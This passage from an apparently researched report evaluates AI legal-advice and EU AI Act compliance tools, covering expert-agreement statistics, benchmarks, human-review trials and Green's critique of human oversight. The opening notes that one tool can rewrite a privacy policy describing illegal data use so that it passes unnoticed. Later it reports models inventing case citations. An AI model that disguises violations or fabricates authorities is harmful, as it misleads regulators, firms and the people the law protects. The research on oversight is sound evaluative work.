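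The score measures how compliant the text seems, not the model's confidence. An illegal policy that wrongly scores 0.95 therefore never reaches a person, while an obvious violation goes to the top of the queue even though a specialist may have little to add. The model can also rewrite a privacy policy that describes an illegal use of data into one that passes, and nobody will be told that the firm still uses the data that way.

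The developers tested only the scoring. They used 15 fictional government statements, five that complied with the law and ten that did not, and the system classified all of them correctly. But the violations were blatant, such as a total embargo on medicines, including essential ones for civilians. The compliant texts scored at least 0.90 and the others at most 0.05, so the test contained no borderline case. With so few texts, the true accuracy could be as low as 80%.

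The developers did not test the rewriting or the escalation, but they did find a bug in the escalation. The system doesn't score the third rewrite before escalating the case to a person, so it escalates even if that rewrite would have passed. They plan to add borderline texts and several annotators, and then try the system on real documents from the city of Trois-Rivières.

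## What specialists find when they check automated compliance advice

No court has yet ruled on the AI Act's high-risk rules, so researchers usually ask a specialist to judge whether a tool's advice is right. Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) did this in *TESSA* with 100 questions that a small company might ask about the Act. TESSA is a version of ChatGPT that the team customised with instructions, a guide to the Act, a list of classified AI uses, and legal updates that a person approves first. The team put the same questions to standard ChatGPT, which ran on the same GPT-5 model without these additions.

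### A lawyer regrades a hundred answers

In a first review, assisted by a language model, 90 of TESSA's answers and 83 of ChatGPT's fully matched the expected ones. A lawyer with more than five years' experience in AI and data protection then checked the results and reduced the full matches to 71 for TESSA and 70 for ChatGPT. The lawyer rated nearly all the other answers "partial". Two of TESSA's answers were wrong or misleading, and none of ChatGPT's were.

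Most of the partial answers were broadly right but left out a nuance, a duty that depends on the company's role, or a practical step. The "partial" rating covers omissions that vary in seriousness, from a missing tip that may do no harm to an omitted duty that may lead a deployer to break the law.

TESSA beat the standard version by only one answer in a hundred, even though the test should have favoured TESSA. The expected answers came partly from a guide that the paper's six authors had written with a colleague, and TESSA had the same guide in its knowledge base.

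The lawyer also rated the quality of each answer, and here the customised tool did worse on the law:

| Answers with the lawyer's top rating, out of 100 | TESSA | Standard ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal alignment | 53 | 67 |
| Low risk of unsupported claims | 61 | 78 |
| Suitable governance advice | 84 | 76 |
| Clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Overall | 59 | 75 |

Sillberg and colleagues conclude that the customisation mainly improved how the advice was structured, not the legal knowledge behind it. The customisation may also have done some harm, because TESSA's instructions make it settle on a use case, a role and a risk level before it answers, so it may assume facts that the question didn't contain. Users would struggle to notice this, because clarity is the only quality in the table that they can easily judge.

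These findings depend on one lawyer, who reviewed existing labels instead of grading the answers from scratch. People tend to stay close to a judgement they have already seen, so a fresh review might have found even fewer full matches. This lawyer may also be unusually strict. The paper doesn't name the reviewer, but one of its authors works at a legal consultancy. If that author did the review, they checked the answers against a key that came partly from their own book.

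The team also asked both tools every question three times, and each tool gave stable answers to 98 of the 100 questions. Some services repeat a question and refer the case to a specialist if the answers differ. That check would have missed most of TESSA's faulty answers, since it would have flagged about two, while the lawyer found fault with 29.

### How far specialists agree with each other

A second lawyer would have shown how much the result depended on the first. Other teams did use several graders, and they report agreement with statistics that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss' kappa extends this idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which Hanif used for the decision-tree experiment, also copes with missing ratings and can treat a 1 and a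 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5. Both kappas have the same scale as alpha, where 0 means chance agreement. The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each answer "yes" to 90% of the questions. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22.

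In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) drafted technical documentation for two AI systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs. They also turned the documentation rules in a draft of the AI Act into 65 yes-or-no questions. To look for gaps in the documents, they used DoXpert, a tool that retrieves relevant paragraphs and has ChatGPT paraphrase them. Filling the gaps roughly doubled the length of the documents. Three legal experts then answered the 65 questions about each document. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% to 88% of the questions, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.15 to 0.46.

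Most of the disagreements were about how much detail is enough. For example, the medical document said "a dedicated team of data scientists" had developed the system. When asked whether the document clearly identified the people responsible, two experts said no because it gave no names, and one said yes.

DoXpert's results are hard to interpret because most of the right answers were "yes". It agreed with the majority of experts on 97% of the questions about the credit system and 85% of those about the medical one. Always answering "yes" would have scored 94% and 82%, only two fewer correct answers per document. The original drafts were a better test because they lacked about half of the required information. On those, DoXpert answered 82% and 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% and 51% for always answering "yes". But the researchers decided the right answers for the drafts themselves,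 without the legal experts.

The study also tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which are now very old. ChatGPT-3.5 rated nearly everything in the incomplete drafts as compliant, while ChatGPT-4 answered "yes" to only about half of the questions on the finished documents. ChatGPT-4 also incorrectly reported that one finished document lacked the EU declaration of conformity.

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a more balanced set of documents in *AIReg-Bench*. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems and steered about two thirds of them towards breaking the Act. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles, such as those on risk management and human oversight. Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, rated how likely the systems were to comply on a scale from 1 to 5, with three people rating each excerpt.

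The annotators' alpha, a measure of how much they agreed, was 0.65, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one harsher than the rest and one more lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79, but the team kept their ratings to avoid choosing data after seeing the results.

Annotators disagreed most about risk management for a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark uses the median, 5, as the right answer. A model that answers 5 is therefore scored as exactly right, and the rating of 1, which indicated a very likely violation, does not affect its score.

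Marino and colleagues compared ten models' ratings with these medians. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.86 and differed from the median by more than one point on only 7 of the 120 excerpts. The 0.86 is not directly comparable with the annotators' 0.65 agreement with each other, because a median smooths out individual quirks. A human would probably also agree more with the panel's median than with any one colleague. A fair comparison would score each annotator against the other people who rated the same excerpt.

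The weaker models were often too lenient. o3 mini's scores were above the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less closely overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that compares a developer's description of an AI system with several laws at once. Three licensed attorneys, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, rated 324 pairs, each consisting of one section of a description and one article of the AI Act or of California's privacy law. They scored each pair from 0 to 5 for the severity of any violation and for the relevance of the section. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pairs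 and not between the raters, was 0.59 for severity and 0.64 for relevance.

The tool came within one point of the attorneys' median severity in 94% of the pairs, but low-severity pairs were common, so a tool that always gave a low score would often have come close too. The tool tended to underestimate severe violations. Yang and colleagues describe this as caution, but underestimating a serious violation is incautious for a company that has to comply.

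The team also chose the test sections to which the tool gave the highest violation scores, so the test provides little evidence about violations in sections with low scores. The tool costs far less than the attorneys, though. The attorneys spent an average of 8.7 hours on the ratings at $50 an hour, or about $435 each. The tool checks a full description against five laws in under two minutes for about $3.

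### Three high-risk, one prohibited, one undecided

In these studies, the experts gave different scores or wanted different amounts of detail. In November 2026, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues ran their hybrid tool, TERE4AI, on two open-source systems, using GPT-6 Astra to propose the facts. They also asked five AI ethics experts to classify the systems, and these experts disagreed about the risk category itself.

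All five experts agreed with the tool that a program for ranking CVs was high-risk. The other system segments medical images and predicts body statistics from the scans. Three experts classified it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one could not tell. The tool chose high-risk because it treated the predictions as biometric categorisation, or sorting people by physical or behavioural characteristics. Two experts, including one who had chosen high-risk, said the documentation didn't support this. So only two of the five chose high-risk without objecting to the tool's reason.

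A majority vote makes the system high-risk, but three votes out of five is weak support. If experts in general were evenly split between "high-risk" and everything else, a panel of five would still produce a majority for "high-risk" half the time. These experts were also not lawyers, and a lawyer might have started with the rules on medical devices. If the provider sold the software as a device that needs a third-party assessment, Article 6(1) would make it high-risk whether or not it categorises people biometrically, though it would still be necessary to determine whether the system is prohibited.

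When specialists differ, the right answer depends on why. If they lack a fact, asking more specialists won't help. The tool left 39 of its 44 standard facts about the imaging software blank, and the team had picked this system because the deciding fact was open to dispute. The expert who could not tell may have given the best answer available from the documentation. In such a case, a useful tool would ask the provider what the body statistics are for and who receives them.

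If specialists have the same facts but apply different standards, they can agree on a standard beforehand. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), for example, four AI engineers and researchers sorted 87 requirements from the Act by whether they address a risk specific to AI, require a process, or require documentation. They first practised on 21 and revised their written instructions until they agreed well enough. Their agreement on the full set, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69.

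That is higher than the lawyers' kappas in the DoXpert study, but the engineers had an easier task and had rehearsed it, so the difference doesn't mean that they understand the law better. The team warns that agreement among people with the same background shows consistency, not correctness. If the instructions had contained a legal mistake, better training would have made all four raters repeat it.

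| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovrano and colleagues | 3 legal experts | Whether documentation contains a required item | Cohen's kappa 0.15 to 0.46, depending on the pair and document |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 attorneys | Severity of violations | Intraclass correlation 0.59 |
| Marino and colleagues | 6 people with legal training, 3 per excerpt | Likelihood of compliance | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 |
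| Schnitzer and colleagues | 4 AI engineers and researchers | Type of requirement | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |
| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | 5 AI ethics experts | Correctness of generated requirements | Krippendorff's alpha −0.13 |

The values can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and statistics differ. The negative alpha has a fairly harmless cause. TERE4AI generated 250 requirements for the two systems, such as what to monitor, and the experts rated a sample of 37. Pairs of experts agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement deserved a high score for correctness, because almost every requirement got one. But one expert gave every requirement a 5 while two gave most of them a 4, and these consistent differences pushed alpha below zero.

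A more important limit of the high scores is that the experts only compared each requirement with the provisions it cited. Nobody rated whether TERE4AI had cited the right provisions or missed some, so the evaluation could not detect omissions, which were the main problem the lawyer found in TESSA's answers.

Specialists can also disagree because the law itself is unsettled, which Hart described as open texture. Only a court can settle such a question, not a panel of specialists, but a tool can still report the disagreement. "Probably high-risk, but there is an argument that it is prohibited" is much more useful to the maker of the imaging software than "high-risk", because prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines. The firm should therefore pay a lawyer to look into that argument, even if only one specialist in five accepts it.

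Some disagreements come from the AI Act's risk categories. The results in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) fit Gasiola's view that transparency duties are not a separate risk level. A language-model tool found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had much more trouble separating "limited" from "minimal" risk, which the benchmark's developers attribute to the Act's failure to define the two clearly. Requiring a system to fit one of these categories may create a question that the law doesn't answer.

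Benchmarks could handle disagreement better by keeping every rating and checking whether a model expresses doubt where the specialists disagree. They could also make the grading more specific. For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), experts wrote questions about the AI Act and criteria that a good answer must meet, and GPT-5.4 checks whether each answer meets them. In early tests, this matched the question author's judgement better than asking the model to compare a whole answer with a reference answer. The criteria still reflect what their author thinks the law requires. They also describe the law as of 1 May 2026, so the July amendments may have made some of them wrong.

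### Can a model stand in for the missing specialist?

Specialists are expensive, so several of these teams also used a model as a grader. TESSA's first review shows the risk, as it accepted 19 more of the tool's answers in full than the lawyer did. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate the same 37 requirements as their experts. The model agreed with the expert majority on correctness every time, but so would a grader that rated everything highly. The model matched the majority on 30 of 36 ratings of whether a requirement was specific to the system, while a grader that rated everything highly would have matched all 36.

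The model's answers may have been more careful than the majority's here. It marked seven requirements as not specific, including all six that at least one expert had marked that way. Counting those answers as errors assumes that the majority was right, the same problem as with the imaging software.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares models with a legal expert on a different task, judging explanations for the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. Agreement between the models and the expert was mostly at a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, which researchers usually call "fair". That figure is uncertain because the sample had only 30 documents and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document. The study used older open models such as Llama and Mixtral, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

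### When raters prefer the machine's advice

Specialists sometimes rate automated advice above human advice. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models available in April 2024 with a lawyer who had one year's experience. All of them worked on a case in which a customer had found an insect in a drink, and advanced law students rated the results without knowing that one set came from a person. The lawyer's email advising the customer scored lower than every model's. GPT-4's email scored highest, and 55% of the students thought a human had written it, compared with 48% for the lawyer's.

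The students' comments suggest that they rewarded detail. They found the lawyer's advice more empathetic and personal but less thorough. Longer advice may be better, or it may only look more competent. Nobody checked whether the customer would have been better off following it.

Legal research was easier to check. Hemrajani asked for at least five relevant Indian cases, and every case the models supplied was either invented or didn't apply, so the lawyer did much better. These same models gave the most highly rated advice, and someone who read only that advice would have had no reason to suspect that their research was unusable. Models have improved a great deal since then, and those that can search legal databases should invent far fewer cases.

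More recent evidence from better-qualified raters also favours the models. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports on a study led by Julian Nyarko at Stanford, in which law professors overwhelmingly preferred AI-generated answers to those of fellow professors and flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. Professors should catch legal errors that students miss, so style alone does not easily explain this result.

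Attorneys who read whole conversations were less impressed. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher (2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 and had attorneys review a sample of the transcripts in their own fields. The attorneys found that the advice was poor and sometimes dangerous, and that the chatbots failed to ask for relevant facts. A chatbot may write an excellent answer to the question it received and still not ask about the fact that would change the answer.

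*LexRubric* (2026) reports that in tests on Chinese law, most strong models score higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultations, where they have to work out what the user wants and organize the facts. This supports Lou and Shin's warning that exam-style scores overstate how well models help people without lawyers.

Escher found that recent chatbots recommend a lawyer less often in high-stakes matters than earlier ones did. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that in November 2026 the testing company Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A chatbot could therefore correctly explain the rights of a tenant facing eviction but fail to direct them to the legal aid office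 that could defend them.

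## Experiments on people reviewing automated recommendations

The lawyer who regraded TESSA's answers only had to find fault with them, whereas a reviewer in a working service has a queue to clear, and most of the answers in it may be right. Experiments can test whether such a reviewer improves the result, but the conclusion depends on the baseline. Many studies compare people who have a tool with people who don't. For a compliance tool, it is more useful to compare a reviewer using the tool with the tool alone, because that is what users get if nobody pays for a reviewer.

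### What a court missed without a tool

A court gives a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a claim. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

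The Stanford team audited 188 cases in which companies that buy old debts had won default judgments. Three trained law students checked each case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view counted as correct. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, it should have required the company to correct errors before granting judgment. Part of the sample came from requests for judgment, selected regardless of outcome. The court had rejected none of these requests, though six had defects that should have barred judgment.

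*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, 2026) compared a legal research system called STARA with a survey of the law that US Department of Labor attorneys had compiled over several months. STARA was 83% accurate when measured against the attorneys' survey, but many of its apparent errors turned out to be provisions the attorneys had missed. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

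### The default-judgment trial

Worledge and colleagues then built a "Default Assistant" on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the software retrieves pages from the case file, extracts quotes and tables, and discards any it can't find in the original documents. After this check, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages.

The trial had 66 law students as reviewers. After 80 minutes of training, which the team designed with one of the court's attorneys, they worked either with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven requirements. The analysis compares 204 case reviews per group, or 408 in total. That is about half of the 792 reviews that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and it isn't clear what happened to the rest.

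Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. The table gives accuracy for each requirement and how many of the 204 reviews were of cases that actually failed it.

| Requirement | Person alone | Tool alone | Pair | Real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proven and within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 32 |
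| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 14 |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 19 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 0 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0 |
| Request no higher than the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 18 |

The tool scored higher than the unaided students on all seven requirements, and students working with the tool scored higher than the tool alone on six. Averaged across the requirements, unaided students scored about 88%, the tool 93%, and students working with the tool 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tool. Adding a student reviewer raised the score by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

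The last row is the exception. There, the students must have overruled right recommendations more often than they corrected wrong ones. But the pair caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, while unaided students caught 11. Worledge and colleagues attribute this improvement to only one or two cases, presumably ones that several students reviewed. If the improvement is real, it would be well worth the loss of two points of accuracy to a debtor.

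Accuracy is a poor measure here because defects were rare. The 204 reviews involved 1,428 decisions and only 89 real defects, so a reviewer who always clicked "Satisfied" would also have scored about 94% while missing every defect. The reported rates imply that the unaided students caught 67 of the 89 defects and raised roughly 145 false alarms, while the assisted students caught 75 and raised roughly 75 false alarms. The assistant mainly cut false alarms, which aren't Los Angeles's main problem, since its court hardly rejects anything. Because the students were already much stricter than the court, the researchers suspect that the assistant would help the court catch more additional defects than it helped the students catch, which is plausible but untested.

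The students caught most of the tool's errors, but across the requirements they still accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting correct recommendations.

The students also worked under easier conditions than court staff, with ten minutes per case instead of four and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. But they were new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. The trial lasted a single session, and reviewers may stop opening the quotes after the tool has been right for months. The team is planning a year-long study at the court.

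### Why a quoted fact is easier to check than a legal judgement

If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date the debtor last paid, the reviewer can click on the citation, read one sentence on page 2 of the complaint, open the supporting exhibit and compare the date with the filing date. Without the citation, they would have to search the whole file for those passages, and files average 55 pages. The time savings fit the explanation that citations help by reducing this searching. Students were 34% faster on the last payment date, but only 18% faster on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and 7% faster on proof of agreement, where they already knew where to look. The two smaller savings were not statistically significant.

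A quote helps the reviewer much less when the legal term is open-textured. Suppose a compliance tool classifies the file sorter's work as a "narrow procedural task" and quotes the product manual, "sorts applications by file type". The quote shows what the product does, but the reviewer still has to weigh the same reasons as before to decide the legal question of whether that task is narrow. The citation may even make a doubtful conclusion look well supported.

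Quotes can also prove only what a document contains, not what it lacks, so a reviewer who reads "Not Satisfied, no evidence found" must search the file to be sure. Compliance tools often rely on this kind of finding, for example when they classify a system as "not high-risk" because nothing in the documentation mentions profiling. The Stanford result therefore supports review of the facts in a classification much more than review of the legal judgement.

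### When the tool is better than its reviewer

Most earlier experiments on human-AI pairs were less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

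That average conceals a split. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%):

- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so adding a person made the AI's result worse.
- In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

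Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. This fits the earlier referral rule that a specialist is worth involving only if they are less likely to err than the tool.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as risk classification does. They gained 0.19 on tasks that required creating something, such as a text, though that gain could be due to chance. A specialist may therefore add more when drafting a company's technical documentation with a tool than when confirming a risk category.

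Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and their results varied so much that the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular tool will do. The Stanford trial departs from the pattern, since the assistant was better than the students, yet students working with it did about as well as the assistant alone.

An experiment closer to advice work follows the older pattern. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance and decided which ones would be wrong. The share of correct suggestions ranged from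 53% to 100% across participants.

| Correct suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers did much better with chatbot suggestions than alone, but those using the best chatbots still scored at least 20 points lower than the chatbots did by themselves. Even when every suggestion was right, the caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They also trusted wrong suggestions. On easy questions, those who saw a wrong suggestion scored 30%, compared with 75% for the control group.

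The caseworkers could barely tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference.

For 35 of the questions, some participants saw a wrong suggestion. On these questions, caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the wrong suggestions and replaced 27% of the right ones with wrong answers. By the error formula from the section on combining tools with experts, reviewers like these would make a tool more accurate only if it was wrong almost 60% of the time.

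But the caseworkers are not specialists in the sense used here. They cover many benefit programmes, and the questions came from mistakes that government eligibility workers make. A benefits lawyer with the policy manual open would surely do better. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for such caseworkers got 85% of the study's questions right, compared with 49% for unaided caseworkers. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when an organisation assigns a reviewer who knows less than the tool, which is a realistic risk.

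Even judges may be worse than a tool at applying rules. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same experimental cases as a group of human judges and followed the law more accurately. That comparison depends on whether departing from a rule because the result seems unfair is scored as an error or as an exercise of judgement. For someone who wants to know how a court would treat them, a reviewer who thinks like a judge could be more useful than a tool that applies the rule strictly.

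### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

Until recently, most randomised trials on legal work used students, and they mostly tested writing rather than checking. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared students' performance on law exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped significantly with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and the effect depended heavily on the student's initial ability. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested students on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

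A newer trial involved about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better at that task than those who didn't. They also did better on a later analysis that everybody wrote without AI. This is useful evidence against the worry among specialists that working with a tool will dull their own reasoning, though the trial covered only one study session.

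Trials with practising professionals mostly measure output. The largest, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomised 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training tailored to it, another received the assistant with general training about technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges with the tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (Telkom University, 2026) reports that the tool and suitable training increased the number of resolved cases by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. This is strong evidence that AI can help an overloaded court resolve more cases, but it doesn't show how often the judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

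In a trial closer to compliance work, four software lawyers checked whether companies could lawfully use certain datasets. According to Worledge and colleagues, who cite the trial, the lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not quantify any change in accuracy. The AI Act debate needs an experiment that takes a compliance tool's classifications, some of them wrong, and randomly assigns specialists to review half of them, which none of these trials did.

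### How much do professionals over-rely?

Researchers often call over-reliance on automated recommendations "automation bias". *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to online workers with little reason to care about the results. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

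An experiment with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, also suggests that background affects whether people follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a statistical model predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The model adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

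Expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. Looking up whether a court case exists is one of the easiest checks a lawyer can make, yet *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a database with more than 2,293 incidents of fictitious citations. Effort seems to be part of the explanation. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work.

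### Can human oversight make a flawed tool look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people are bad at this oversight. They follow wrong advice and override right advice, and training does not reliably fix this. Yet the requirement lets an agency justify adopting a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and it lets the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong.

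The same could happen with compliance tools. A vendor that adds "reviewed by a lawyer" to every result will make users more confident. If the lawyer corrects only a fifth of the errors, that extra confidence is mostly undeserved. The AI Act creates a similar incentive by exempting some human-reviewed text from its labelling duty.

An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues supports Green. They had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not filter out the bad advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced their choices.

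*Man and machine* (2026), by contrast, reviews studies of the risk scores that some courts use and concludes that they do not suggest over-reliance by judges. The scores have at most a very modest effect on decisions, and one study found that this effect shrank over time. These findings don't show that judges are right to override the scores, because a judge who ignores a tool rejects its right answers as well as its errors.

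The Stanford trial is a better reply to Green because it measured both. It shows that people can catch most of a tool's errors when they have training, enough time and evidence they can verify. Green could fairly answer that few overseers work under such conditions. In a 2025 comment on how companies review automated account bans, Green pointed out that reviewers have tight schedules and many cases (reproduced in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

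Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would review both. Operators could still use specialist review, but they couldn't assume that it works, which seems reasonable given how much the results above differ.

### Remedies

**Cited evidence** has the most support of these remedies, but less than the Stanford result suggests. That trial compared an assistant that supplied citations with no assistant. No group saw the recommendations without the quotes, so we can't tell how much the quotes contributed. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring this, because it compared two kinds of help for 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original text cut their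 time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries neither saved time nor improved the work.

Explanations without sources are less promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, presumably because a fluent explanation is persuasive even when it is wrong.

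Having the specialist answer before seeing the tool's result makes most sense for open-textured terms, where a quote helps least, but it removes most of the time saving. The students who audited the Los Angeles judgments worked this way. Three of them spent 14 minutes each on a case, about 42 minutes in total, compared with the four minutes the court takes.

The final stage of the Minnesota trial offers some indirect evidence. Students used AI to revise analysis they had written without it. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, so evidently some students gave up good answers of their own. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Schwarcz, one of the researchers, thinks fatigue and time pressure may have contributed. Chance may also have contributed, because a draft that scores unusually high partly through luck will tend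 to score lower the next time. Everyone used AI at this stage, so there is no comparison group to separate this effect from a real decline. A service that has reviewers form their own answer first could at least require them to give a reason whenever they abandon it.

If extra work discourages people from correcting errors, rejecting an answer should take no more effort than approving it. Many review screens probably make rejection harder, because approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation. An operator could ask for a short reason in both cases.

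**Planted errors.** Gosciak and colleagues planted wrong suggestions to measure reliance, not to reduce it. A service could do the same with its own reviewers by adding known wrong answers to their queue and withdrawing them before any user sees them. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The caseworkers could not judge when to trust the tool. Telling reviewers their results might help them do so, but none of these studies tested this.

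Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting right answers, and the caseworkers already changed more than a quarter of the right answers on the questions where the researchers could make a comparison. The operator should therefore also mix in answers it knows to be right and count how many the reviewers change. The operator would then have the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on a human reviewer.

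## Advice services that use tools and experts together

Free advice services in the UK have more clients than they can help. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that half of the member organisations that answered a survey had turned people away in the past year for lack of capacity. In a poll for the same report, 35% of UK adults said they had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT for help with issues like money, benefits, housing or the law. AdviceUK represents advice organisations and wants more funding for them, so it has reason to stress the shortage. The shortage still matters when judging the services below, because people who can't get help from a tool and an adviser together may not get an adviser at all.

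### How a question goes through Caddy

Caddy began at the Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) then helped develop a version for wider use. Trainee advisers who got stuck used to message a supervisor, and according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, there were too few experienced supervisors to keep up.

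Suppose a client asks whether her benefits will change now that her adult son has moved back in. The adviser types the question into the office's chat software. A tool called Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a language model drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who approves or rejects it and can add comments. According to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in their own words.

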